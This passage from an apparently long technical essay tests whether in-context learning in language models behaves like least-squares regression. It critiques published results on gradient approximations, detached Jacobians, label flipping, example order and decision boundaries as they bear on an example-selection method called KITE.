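| 30–35% | 0.53% (7.3%) | 0.28% (5.3%) | 0.13% (3.6%) | 4.6% (21%) |
| 35–40% | 1.40% (12%) | 0.37% (6.1%) | 0.30% (5.5%) | 5.2% (23%) |

The paper's main claim is that the error is below 1%. Even by the squared measure, the error exceeds 1% for DeepSeek-7B in the last row and for Llama-3.1-8B in every row but the first. An appendix gives the figures for Llama-3.1-8B and for three smaller models, whose largest errors are between 0.96% and 2.8%. More than 80% of random sets lay within 30% of the reference prompt, so the last two rows describe a minority of cases.

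The distances are hard to interpret. If unrelated tokens had perpendicular embeddings of equal length, two prompts 40% apart would differ in only about 8% of their positions. Two random sets of reviews surely differ in more positions than that. The distances may look small because unrelated tokens have similar embeddings in these models, or because the prompts share a lot of padding and template text.

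A more serious problem is that the error is measured relative to the output, while choosing between prompts depends on the change in the output. Suppose the logit is 5.0 at the reference prompt and 5.4 at another prompt, and the tangent predicts 4.9. The squared relative error is (0.5/5.4)², or 0.86%, which meets the 1% standard even though the tangent predicts a fall and the logit rises. Predicting no change would have given a smaller error, 0.55%.

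The comparison that would reveal this is the ratio

Σ (estimated output − actual output)² / Σ (reference output − actual output)²,

summed over prompts and queries. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 for assuming no change, so anything above 1 would mean that the gradient made the predictions worse. For the softmax head, it is about 0.18 over the three swaps. Zhang and colleagues give only errors relative to the output or the loss, and these can't be converted into this ratio without knowing how much the output varies between prompts.

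The published errors appear to grow more slowly with distance than a tangent's would. Close to the reference prompt, a tangent's error grows with the square of the distance, so its squared error should grow with the fourth power, or by a factor of about 21 from the middle of the first band to the middle of the last. Even across the smallest gap between the two bands, from 20% to 35%, the factor would be 9.4. In the published figures, it is between 3.3 and 7.6 for all seven models. This is close to the growth expected from assuming no change, where the error is roughly proportional to distance and its square should grow by a factor of about 4.6.

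The gradient may still be useful, because a tangent that captured half of every change would also leave an error proportional to distance. The Coin-Flip result suggests that the gradient does capture some of the change. But the proportional error also suggests that these prompts are too far apart for the usual second-order error term to dominate. If so, the method's success is an empirical finding about gradients in these models and does not follow from smoothness alone.

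Two side experiments also suggest that the output may often vary little. With three examples in the prompt, accuracy was about 89.5% on SST-2 and 74.2% on customer reviews, whether the examples had their true labels, labels from the model, or random ones. Zhang and colleagues also changed the order of eight examples and found that the variance in the loss was below 2% of its mean, from which they conclude that order hardly matters. But variance is also a squared quantity, so the standard deviation can be a much larger fraction of the mean. If the mean loss were 0.3, a variance of 2% of that would be 0.006, and the standard deviation would be about 0.08, roughly a quarter of the mean.

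### Golden's detached Jacobian

Golden reports far smaller errors. In the first version, from May 2025, the error was about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and about 10⁻³ in half precision. The journal version, Golden (2025), *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reduces this to below 10⁻¹³ by using double precision, for models with up to 14 billion parameters. However, these numbers are for a pointwise linear map and don't measure how well a tangent works.

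The method relies on the fact that each nonlinear step in many recent language models can be written as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. Golden runs the model on one prompt and records x\*, the value that reaches each step. The matrices are then frozen at those values:

- Normalisation divides x by √var(x). The frozen version divides x by √var(x\*), which is a constant.
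- The Swish activation is x · sigmoid(x). The frozen version is x · sigmoid(x\*), so the gate that scales x no longer moves.
- Attention multiplies a matrix of softmax weights by the value vectors. The frozen version keeps the weights from the original run, and the values remain a linear function of x.

The other layers in these models are matrix multiplications with no constant added, so the whole frozen model is linear in the prompt's embeddings. Differentiating it gives one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each input token, and the sum of J⁺ᵢxᵢ over the tokens equals the original output embedding.

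This equality is exact by algebra, so the error shrinks as the arithmetic gets more precise, whereas the error of a real approximation would level off. A network with random weights would pass the same test if it had the same kinds of layers. The tiny error therefore confirms that the calculation is correct, but it isn't evidence about what the model has learned.

Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by x does not reproduce the output, because the Jacobian includes the effect of x on the gates, normalisers and attention weights. In the extreme case of normalisation alone, x/√var(x), doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of x is zero and the Jacobian multiplied by x gives zero instead of the output.

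When the prompt changes, the frozen quantities are often the ones that matter most. In the softmax head, the review of the cast gets a weight of 0.69 and the review of the plot gets 0.31, so the output is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38. The text of a review affects this head only through the weights. With the weights frozen, the map reproduces the original output exactly, but it still predicts 0.38 when (2, 0) is replaced with (3, 0) or (4, 0). In a full transformer, the value vectors also depend on the text, so the frozen map would predict some change, but it would still leave out any shift in attention from one example to another.

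The frozen map is also not unique. Llama 3 models use an activation that multiplies Swish(Wx) by Zx, where W and Z are learned matrices. Golden freezes Swish(Wx) and lets Zx vary with the input. Freezing Zx and the sigmoid gate inside Swish, and letting Wx vary instead, would reproduce the output equally well with a different matrix.

In a steering experiment, Golden computed a detached Jacobian at a middle layer for the prompt "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a second prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into the hidden state for the second prompt. Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden reasonably takes this as evidence that the matrix captures meaning. But it also shows that the matrix carries the first prompt's answer over to the second, whereas a useful local approximation would have given something close to the model's normal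 response to the second prompt.

The journal version drops "locally linear" from the title and replaces it with "pointwise linear" in the text. Golden adds there that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different a short distance from the input, because the model's response is highly curved, but that this matters less for language models because real inputs come from a fixed vocabulary. That is a fair defence if the aim is to explain one answer, but choosing examples means comparing prompts made of different words, so an approximation has to hold across the distance between them.

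A rapidly changing detached Jacobian isn't evidence that the tangent approximation is poor. The function f(x) = x + 1 equals its tangent everywhere, but the linear map that reproduces its output is multiplication by 2 at x = 1 and by 1.5 at x = 2. Testing whether a language model is locally linear requires changing the input and comparing the outputs, or comparing ordinary Jacobians at different inputs.

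### Linearity layer by layer

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, April 2026) makes the second kind of comparison. The aim is to steer a model by adding vectors to its hidden states while it runs. To choose these vectors, Skifstad, Yang and Chou need to predict how a change at one layer will affect later layers. They approximate each layer by its Jacobian at an average hidden state, and reuse that matrix for every prompt.

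A linear approximation may work better for one layer than for a whole model. A transformer layer adds its attention and feed-forward results to its input, so part of its output is the input unchanged, which is exactly linear. If the rest of the layer also had the same Jacobian at every hidden state that occurs in practice, one matrix and a constant would describe the layer for all prompts. That would be much stronger than local linearity around a single prompt.

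To test how similar the Jacobians are, Skifstad and colleagues take the singular value decomposition of each one, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, the columns of U are the output directions they lead to, and Σ contains the strengths. Keeping only the m strongest directions, they define the similarity of two Jacobians W and X as

‖(U_W Σ_W)ᵀ U_X Σ_X‖\* / (‖Σ_W‖ ‖Σ_X‖).

The starred norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the unstarred norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score ranges from 0, when the main output directions are perpendicular, to 1.

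Skifstad and colleagues computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and compared every pair. They used random matrices as a baseline for chance agreement. With unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. With prompts about a single concept, such as clouds, the similarity was more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle ones. They report consistent results for other models.

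The score leaves out V, so it doesn't compare input directions. For example, if W = [1 0; 0 0] and X = [0 1; 0 0], W responds only to the first coordinate of its input and X only to the second, but the score is 1 because their outputs lie along the same direction. The score is also 1 for W and −W, even though their outputs are always opposite. A high score therefore means that a layer tends to move hidden states along the same few directions whatever the prompt. It doesn't show that the Jacobian at one hidden state predicts the response at another. Showing that would require comparing the full matrices or their effects on the same change in input.

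In their second test, Skifstad and colleagues examine how errors build up over the layers. If δ is the distance between a hidden state and the reference state at some layer, the error of the linear approximation there is at most ½Lδ², where L depends on the layer's curvature. Later layers then amplify or shrink that error. They combine these effects into a bound on the total deviation, estimating L for each layer. In ten runs of Gemma-2-2B, the deviation stayed within the bound at every layer.

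In those runs, a feedback controller measured how far the hidden state was from the reference at each layer and pushed it back, which kept δ small and limited the errors passed on to later layers. Nothing corrects the hidden states this way when a model reads an ordinary prompt. The estimate of L was also the largest value observed in sampled runs of the same kind, which makes it less surprising that the bound held.

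Without such corrections, modest errors could compound across Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. If the linear approximation overstated the effect of a change by 5% at every layer, the final estimate would be about 3.6 times too large. Real errors probably cancel to some extent, but the similarity scores don't measure how much. The weaker agreement in the middle layers also matters, because the effect of every change to the prompt has to pass through them.

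Even perfect linearity in this sense would leave out the main effect of swapping an example. Skifstad and colleagues treat each layer as a function of the last token's hidden state, with the rest of the prompt held fixed. Replacing the review of the cast changes the hidden states at that review's tokens, and attention then carries the difference to the last token. The content of the examples reaches the answer this way in the circuit that Cho and colleagues found. A swap therefore changes both the state that enters each layer at the last token and the function that the layer applies to it. Skifstad and colleagues' results support linear predictions for small changes to the last token's hidden state much more than for changes of prompt.

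Even for such pushes, the response can be linear over only a short range. The essay *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* uses a Taylor expansion to derive a radius within which the quadratic and cubic terms stay small relative to the linear one. In the models tested, this radius predicted where steering stopped behaving linearly. At one setting, the response failed a linearity test on 92% of inputs in the median case. These failures are compatible with the similarity scores, because a layer can keep moving hidden states in the same directions long after the size of the movement stops being proportional to the push.

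## The case against: labels, order and irregular boundaries

The least-squares account makes predictions that researchers can check on models trained on text. Once the examples are in the prompt, ridge regression predicts

ŷ = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = zᵀV⁻¹xᵢ.

If a language model behaves like this, wrong labels should ruin its answers, because the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. Reordering the examples should change nothing, because V and the sum are the same in any order. The boundary between two answers should be straight, because the model applies the same θ̂ to every query. Changing one label should have the same effect whatever the other labels are, because the weights don't depend on the labels. Sceptics have evidence against all four predictions, though the evidence is stronger for some.

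### Random and flipped labels

In the film-review case, the weights of 0.8 and 0.4 gave a prediction of 0.4, and flipping both labels gives −0.4. If a coin toss decides each label, the prediction is equally likely to be 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 or −1.2, so it has the right sign half the time. Under least squares, random labels should therefore reduce accuracy to chance. Flipping every label should reverse every prediction, so a model that scored 90% on a two-class task with true labels would score 10% with flipped ones.

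In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt. Replacing the true labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. In three of four further comparisons, on two smaller models, prompts in which every label was wrong kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of having examples. The drops were small partly because some models scored poorly even with true labels. Min and colleagues note that several were no better than guessing on many of the classification datasets.

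*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the earlier result, that models are insensitive to labels, did not hold in all settings. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reported that large models' predictions followed flipped labels and small models' predictions did not. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels.

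*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the flipping test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. This table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the five two-class datasets, with eight examples in the prompt. The last column gives the mirror-image accuracy that least squares predicts.

| Dataset | No examples | True labels | Flipped labels | Mirror image |
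|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 7.5 |
| IMDB film reviews | 92.4 | 93.7 | 48.4 | 6.3 |
| ETHOS hate speech | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| MRPC paraphrases | 69.2 | 64.6 | 44.7 | 35.4 |
| QQP duplicate questions | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 21.6 |

Flipping the labels roughly halved accuracy on film reviews. This drop is much larger than the 2022 results suggest, but only about half of what least squares predicts. The oddest result is on QQP, where eight examples with flipped labels raised accuracy by 31 points over no examples, so they must have helped in some way other than by pairing inputs with the right labels.

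Krishna Kumar also reports that models "override" the meaning of labels at a rate of exactly zero. The rate would be zero for any model, because the measure counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, and no answer can match both.

Other recent work suggests that models can learn flipped labels if they get enough examples. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the tested models learned flipped-label tasks, including some with little more than a billion parameters. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model could also learn flipped sentiment labels for financial news, but it needed substantially more examples to do this than to adopt a persona.

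Lin and Lee's *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* uses a made-up operation, @, that adds two numbers and then adds one. After three examples, such as 1 @ 5 = 7, GPT-3.5 put 93% of its probability on 13, the ordinary sum, as the value of 5 @ 8. After 30 more examples, it put 66% on the correct answer, 14. In their account, a few examples mostly help the model retrieve a task it has already learned, while many examples teach it a new one.

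### Pre-trained knowledge as a prior

A defender can accept all this by giving the linear model some prior knowledge. Ridge regression normally shrinks the coefficients towards zero, but it can shrink them towards any vector θ₀, which here stands for what the model believed before reading the examples. The prediction becomes

z·θ₀ + Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ·θ₀),

so a label moves the answer only to the extent that it differs from what the model expected. Suppose θ₀ = (0.5, 0.5), which predicts the labels of both film reviews exactly. The prediction for the query then depends on the labels and on β, which sets the strength of the prior.

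| β | True labels | Random labels, on average | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

With β = 20, wrong labels weaken the answer, but reversing it would take more examples. This fits most of the experiments. It could even fit QQP, if the model starts out favouring one answer for every input and a mixture of both labels corrects that. The selection rule still holds, because θ₀ does not appear in zᵀV⁻¹z.

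The repair needs a large β, but KITE's accuracy experiments used 0.02, at which two examples overrule the prior almost completely. When β is large compared with the squared lengths of the embeddings, the gain from adding an example is close to (z·x)²/β², whatever else is in the prompt. The rule then scores each example separately by its similarity to the query, as nearest-neighbour retrieval does, and hardly penalises duplicates. So there is little reason to prefer KITE to nearest neighbours under the version of the linear model that best fits the label experiments.

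Some evidence supports the reply that sceptics tested too wide a neighbourhood. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that when a prompt's examples resembled the query, random labels significantly lowered performance on almost all datasets. KITE also favours examples that resemble the query, and least squares tends to give them large weights.

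Another reply is that only the ranking of examples matters, and KITE can rank them without labels. Min and colleagues' results partly support this. Replacing the examples' inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings, more than random labels did, so the inputs are worth choosing well.

However, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, found that some correctly labelled examples reduce accuracy. They prompted models as recent as Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 with 32 film-review examples and replaced between a quarter and all of the examples with edited versions. A typical edit turned "I can say" into "I can't say" in a sentence of praise and changed the label to negative. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across model families and sizes, sometimes below the level reached with no examples. Adding an example never increases predictive uncertainty,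 so this measure cannot be used to detect such harm. An encoder may also give the edited sentence nearly the same embedding as the original, in which case the rule would rate the two about equally.

### The order of the examples

Order sensitivity was well known before 2025. Studies from 2021 and 2022 found that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and that the worst orders brought accuracy close to chance.

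Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured the effect in newer models. For each task they drew 10 sets of examples, put each set in 10 different orders, and recorded the accuracy on 500 test questions. They define order sensitivity as the standard deviation across orders of the same set, and selection sensitivity as the standard deviation across sets with the order fixed. Over all models and tasks, order sensitivity averaged 1.97 points and selection sensitivity 2.25 points.

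| Model | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.34 | 1.98 |

With a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten orders typically differ by about six points. This gap is much smaller than in the early results for GPT-3, but least squares predicts no gap.

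The similarity between the two columns is weak evidence because random scatter could account for some of it. If reordering flipped answers at random and no order was better than any other, a model with 80% accuracy could still show a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points in accuracy across orders on 500 questions. Changing the examples would cause the same kind of scatter, which brings the two measures closer together.

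It isn't clear that larger models avoid the problem. Li and colleagues found that they varied less within most families, but Llama 3 8B varied more than the 1B and 3B versions. For GPT-5 nano, the only proprietary model in the study, order mattered more than selection. The study did not test the full GPT-5 or any Claude model.

A defender of the linear model could apply it to the response averaged over all orders of the examples, which cannot depend on the order. Five examples can be ordered in 120 ways, so in practice a random sample of orders would do. Averaging removes one obvious source of nonlinearity, but it does not make the response linear.

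How much a method loses by ignoring order is a separate question. Wu, Lin and colleagues, in *Prompt Optimization with EASE*, designed a method in 2024 to take order into account. EASE looks for one sequence of five examples that works well for a whole task. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Draw 50,000 random sequences and keep those whose examples are most similar to a set of validation questions.
2. Embed each remaining sequence as a single piece of text, so that different orders get different vectors.
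3. Use a small neural network to predict each sequence's validation accuracy from its vector, and add a bonus for uncertainty.
4. Test the sequence with the highest total on the language model, and retrain the network on the result.

After 165 tests, EASE returns the best sequence it has tried. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it scored highest or tied for highest on 17 of 19 language tasks.

Wu and colleagues also tried a version of EASE that averages the embeddings of the five examples, which gives the same vector for every order. They compared the two on four unfamiliar tasks, such as sentiment classification with reversed labels, at six levels of label noise. Across these 24 settings, validation accuracy averaged 61.1% for EASE, 59.3% for the version that ignores order, and 52.5% for the best competing method, which tries random sequences of the examples most similar to the validation questions. So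 order accounted for only about a fifth of EASE's advantage over the best competing method. On separate test questions, EASE averaged 40.9% and the version that ignores order 38.3%. That version still ran each set in a particular order and kept the best result, so it could benefit from a lucky order but couldn't predict one.

This suggests that one can choose the examples first and deal with their order afterwards. On classification tasks, Li and colleagues found that trying 16 to 32 orders on a development set was enough to reach more than 98% of the accuracy of the best order. An order that worked well on one mathematics dataset was no better than a random order on another, so the search has to be repeated for each task. Ignoring order therefore seems a tolerable simplification when choosing examples, even though order does affect the model's response.

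### Irregular boundaries between answers

With the examples fixed, the linear prediction changes sign where z·θ̂ = 0, which is a straight line in two dimensions. In the film-review case, where θ̂ = (0.4, 0.4), praise of the acting and criticism of the story cancel out along this line.

In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped these boundaries directly. Each example was a pair of numbers, such as "64 24", with the label Foo or Bar. The true boundary was a straight line, a circle, or the gap between two interlocking half-moons. Zhao and colleagues kept the examples fixed and queried the model for a label at each point on a 50-by-50 grid. They tested seven models, from a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, with up to 256 examples.

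The models' prediction maps had ragged edges and isolated patches of the wrong label, even with 128 examples in the prompt and two classes that a straight line separated perfectly. Changing the order of 32 examples moved the boundary, and swapping the class names Foo and Bar changed predictions, although the names mean nothing. Yet as the number of examples grew, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on held-out points rose about as fast as that of standard classifiers.

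Zhao and colleagues then tried to make the boundaries smoother.

| Change | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|
| Larger model | No clear effect |
| More examples, from 8 to 256 | Still fragmented |
| Fine-tuning on the examples in the prompt | Still fragmented |
| Fine-tuning the embedding or attention layers on 1,000 other classification tasks | Smoother |
| Adding labelled examples at the points where the model was least certain | Smoother |

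Fine-tuning only on tasks with straight-line boundaries also smoothed the boundaries for circles, half-moons, and tasks with three or four classes. Small transformers trained from scratch on such tasks learned smooth boundaries too, which agrees with the results of Garg and colleagues on linear functions. Transformers can evidently learn to classify smoothly from examples in a prompt, but training on text did not teach the language models to do so.

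It is hard to tell from these maps how far the models are from linear. Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye, and a map shows only the sign of the model's score. Suppose inputs run from 0 to 100, the score rises by 0.02 per unit of distance from the true line, and reading numbers as text adds an irregular error of up to 0.1. The label could then be wrong anywhere within five units of the line, and the map would show a ragged band ten units wide, even though the score is never more than 0.1 from a linear function. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of Llama 2 7B, the labels that changed were mostly in regions where the model gave each class a probability of about 50%, which fits this explanation.

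The test's results on six text datasets add little. The prompts contained two numbers for each text instead of the text itself. These numbers came from compressing the text's embedding with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so even a straight boundary between the original embeddings could look crooked in two dimensions.

Narrowing the neighbourhood is a weak defence, because smoothness within a smaller region would not help to compare prompts. On a scale of 0 to 100, one step on the grid is about two units, and steps of this size could change the answer. Whole numbers allow few smaller steps, and changes to ordinary text cannot be arbitrarily small either.

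The reply about larger models also fails for the models tested, since GPT-4o's map was fragmented too. GPT-4o is more than two years old, however. The ranking reply is stronger, because if the errors are mostly close to the boundary, a set of examples that gives a good linear fit could still tend to give high accuracy. KITE can also let θ change with the query, but that doesn't explain a ragged boundary in a task where one straight line is correct for every query.

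### Whether contributions add up

With the inputs fixed, changing the i-th label from +1 to −1 lowers the linear prediction by 2wᵢ, whatever the other labels are. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) comes close to testing this. Its prompts contained eight short descriptions of animals, each labelled "dog" or "cat", and Liu varied the number labelled "cat" before asking about descriptions of dogs.

When all eight labels were "cat", the accuracy of six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters fell to between 0% and 12%. Least squares would predict this if the weights have a positive sum. In another experiment, the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42% to 67% on the nonsense words. This is also consistent with least squares, because a fit with a separate score for each label gives a score of zero to any label it has not seen.

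The effect of the eighth "cat" label seems too large for additivity. Qwen3-8B was right about 86% of the time with four "cat" and four "dog" labels, 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels, and never with eight. Accuracy can fall suddenly even if the effects are additive, because a steadily falling score can cross zero for many queries at once. But if the scores for different queries follow a normal distribution with a constant spread, going from four "cat" labels to seven lowered the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations per label, while the eighth lowered it by at least 2. By this rough calculation, the last label had about five times the effect of each earlier one, apparently because it removed the word "dog" from the labels altogether.

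Other tests delete parts of a prompt instead of changing labels. They test KITE less directly, because least squares predicts that examples interact, but they do test the additive scores used in CASE and similar methods.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fitted its sparse additive model of sentence deletions to the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the model's original response. The logit suits a linear model better than the probability does because it can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) kept both the sparse model and the logit.

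In one example with 98 sentences, 32 deletion experiments were enough to fit the additive model. Only two sentences mattered much, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone. On news summaries and two question-answering datasets, the additive model ranked the effects of new random deletions well, and it matched or beat the other methods. This is partly because a response often depends on only a few sentences, and an additive model must fit when the response depends on just one.

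Additive models fail when parts of a prompt interact. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the logit of the correct answer is 4 if the prompt includes either or both of them and −4 if it includes neither. The best additive model predicts 6 with both, 2 with one and −2 with neither. It explains two thirds of the variation and ranks the prompts that state the fact above the one that doesn't, but it predicts that adding the second copy raises the logit by 4, when it has no effect. Now suppose a review is positive when two particular words are both present or both absent, and negative otherwise. An additive model explains none of this variation.

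*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions between words. Its example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where additive methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment. SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, each depending on whether the number of unmasked words in some group is odd or even. An additive model keeps only groups of one word, while SPEX also keeps a few larger groups, which it finds with techniques from error-correcting codes.

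Kang and colleagues scored each method by R², the share of the variation in output that it explains when random parts of the input are masked. A method earns no credit for predicting no change. On film reviews, questions that require several documents, and questions that involve arithmetic or counting, SPEX reproduced the outputs up to 20% more faithfully than additive methods. But with its settings, SPEX would need roughly 38,000 runs of the model for an input with 1,000 parts. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets.

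These results are compatible, since additive models often capture much of the effect of deleting sentences, and interactions account for a meaningful part of the rest. The ContextCite results support the reply that only the ranking matters, because they measure how well the additive model ranks deletions. However, these experiments divided the input into words and sentences, not labelled examples, and CASE's additive score was a poor guide to the best set of worked examples.

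## Whether the parameters can depend on the query

A footnote in KITE allows θ to change with the query, but the labels in the example bank stay the same. For example, the review of the cast keeps its positive label whether the query is about a comedy or a documentary, so every query's θ has to fit the same labels.

Suppose two queries have coefficients θ and θ′, and the labels obey the linear rule exactly for both. Then xᵢ·θ and xᵢ·θ′ both equal yᵢ, and therefore

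xᵢ·(θ − θ′) = 0 for every example in the bank.

If the examples span the embedding space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so θ = θ′. In the film-review case, the review of the cast fixes the first coefficient at 0.5 and the review of the plot fixes the second at 0.5, whatever the query is.

### What noise and missing dimensions allow

If the examples do not span the space, θ − θ′ can be any vector perpendicular to all of them, but no other. Singh and colleagues tested commercial models with banks of 2,000 examples whose embeddings had 3,072 or 4,096 coordinates, which leaves at least 1,072 dimensions free. This freedom does not help to choose examples, because the part of the query perpendicular to every example in the bank adds the same amount to zᵀV⁻¹z for every possible prompt.

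Noise also weakens the argument, because noisy labels determine θ only approximately. Suppose half of a bank's n reviews have the embedding (2, 0), half have (0, −2), and the label noise has variance one. A least-squares fit to the whole bank then has a standard error of 1/√(2n) for each coefficient, which is 0.5 for two reviews and 0.01 for 5,000. The coefficients for two queries could differ by roughly this much without the labels clearly contradicting either set.

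The standard error of the response grows with the number of embedding dimensions. If the 8,534 reviews in the SST-5 bank had 768-dimensional embeddings of length one, spread evenly in all directions, the standard error at a query of length one would be √(768/8534), or 0.30. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the standard error would be larger in some directions and smaller in others.

Noise cannot, however, account for a large systematic difference between the parameters for two queries, θ and θ′. If the noise is ηᵢ for the first query, it must be ηᵢ + xᵢ·(θ − θ′) for the second, which depends on the example's features, and KITE's error bound requires noise that doesn't depend on them. With a bank much larger than the number of dimensions, the equation can therefore hold for every example and every query only if θ is nearly constant.

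KITE could drop the footnote. The selection rule contains z but not θ, so it would still choose different examples for different queries, and the fitted θ̂ would vary with the examples. But if one linear rule described the whole bank, there would be little reason to choose five examples. Ridge regression on all 8,534 labels would have lower predictive uncertainty than ridge regression on any five, and it would not need a language model.

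To keep coefficients that depend on the query, one has to weaken the equation. Varying-coefficient models do this by giving each example its own context cᵢ and assuming

yᵢ = xᵢ·θ(cᵢ) + ηᵢ.

The labels can stay fixed here when the query changes, because each label depends on the coefficients for its own context, not the query's. An example is informative about a query if their contexts are close. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) compares the examples in a prompt to such a neighbourhood of contexts. An example's context could be its position in embedding space or the task it belongs to.

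### Local linear regression

If the context is the position in embedding space, the linear rule has to hold only near the query. *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots* (Cleveland, 1979) fits a separate model of this kind at each target point. It takes a chosen fraction of the data closest to that point, gives each item a weight that falls to zero with distance, and usually fits a straight line by weighted least squares.

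One of Cleveland's examples uses blood tests from 158 workers at lead smelters. Typical blood lead levels followed a curve as zinc protoporphyrin, a marker of lead exposure, rose to 400 micrograms per decilitre, and were flat above that. The slope therefore depended on which worker's blood lead one wanted to predict, even though the measurements stayed fixed.

For inputs with one coordinate, Fan (1992), in *Design-adaptive Nonparametric Regression*, chooses a and b to minimise

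Σ (yᵢ − a − b(xᵢ − z))² K((xᵢ − z)/h).

The prediction at z is a. The kernel K gives the weights, and h is the width of the window. Both a and b depend on z.

The prediction is a weighted average Σ wᵢyᵢ, where the weights add up to 1 and Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − z) = 0. To find its bias, expand the true function f around the query:

f(xᵢ) = f(z) + f′(z)(xᵢ − z) + ½f″(z)(xᵢ − z)² + …

In the weighted average, the first term gives f(z), the right answer, and the second cancels. The remaining terms produce the bias, which is of order h² because only examples within a distance of about h of z have much weight. The variance is of order 1/(nh) because a window of width h contains a number of examples proportional to nh.

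Suppose f(x) = x², the query is z = 1, the noise has variance one, and there are 100 examples per unit of length. If every example within h of the query has equal weight, the bias is h²/3 and the variance is 1/(200h).

| h | Examples in the window | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.341 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.130 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 0.021 | 0.141 | 0.143 |
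| 0.1 | 20 | 0.003 | 0.224 | 0.224 |

The best window here is about 0.41. In general it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), and the mean squared error then falls in proportion to n^(−4/5). Fan (1993) proved in *Local Linear Regression Smoothers and Their Minimax Efficiencies* that, for large samples and functions with a bounded second derivative, no other weighted average of the labels has a smaller worst-case error.

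A selection rule based on this model would need weights in the design matrix,

V = βI + Σ kᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where kᵢ is between 0 and 1 and falls with the example's distance from the query. The earlier formula for the gain still works if √kᵢ·xᵢ replaces xᵢ. The embeddings would also need an extra coordinate that always equals 1, because KITE's equation has no constant term and a tangent generally does.

### How an unweighted rule can prefer distant examples

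KITE's design matrix has no such weights, so an example counts fully however far it is from the query. Take y = x² and z = 1 again, with noiseless labels and β = 1. This table compares two possible first picks.

| Example | Gain | Uncertainty left | Prediction | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 10, y = 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 1 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 |

The rule picks x = 10, which leads to an error of 8.9. The linear model's uncertainty is only 0.01, a standard error of 0.1, so it doesn't indicate an error this large. Once x = 10 is in the prompt, adding x = 1, which has the same input as the query and the correct answer, would gain about 0.0001. The diversity term widens the gap between the two examples in the first choice. With λ = 0.5, x = 10 scores 3.30 and x = 1 scores 0.85.

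Gaussian weights of width 1 would reduce the gain from x = 10 to practically zero and leave the gain from x = 1 at 0.5. The kernel version of KITE gives the same two gains with a Gaussian kernel. It also avoids the fixed-label problem, because the slope of its response function h can change from place to place without query-dependent parameters. The width of the kernel then determines how local the rule is. For embeddings of length one, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives two perpendicular embeddings a similarity of 0.37, so it hardly restricts the choice to a neighbourhood.

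A defender of the linear rule can reply that the example x = 10 is picked first only because it is ten times as long as the query. When all embeddings have the same length, the rule first picks the example with the largest absolute cosine similarity to the query, which is usually the nearest neighbour. The missing constant term also matters less, because on a sphere a linear function without a constant can match both the value and the slope of a smooth response at the query.

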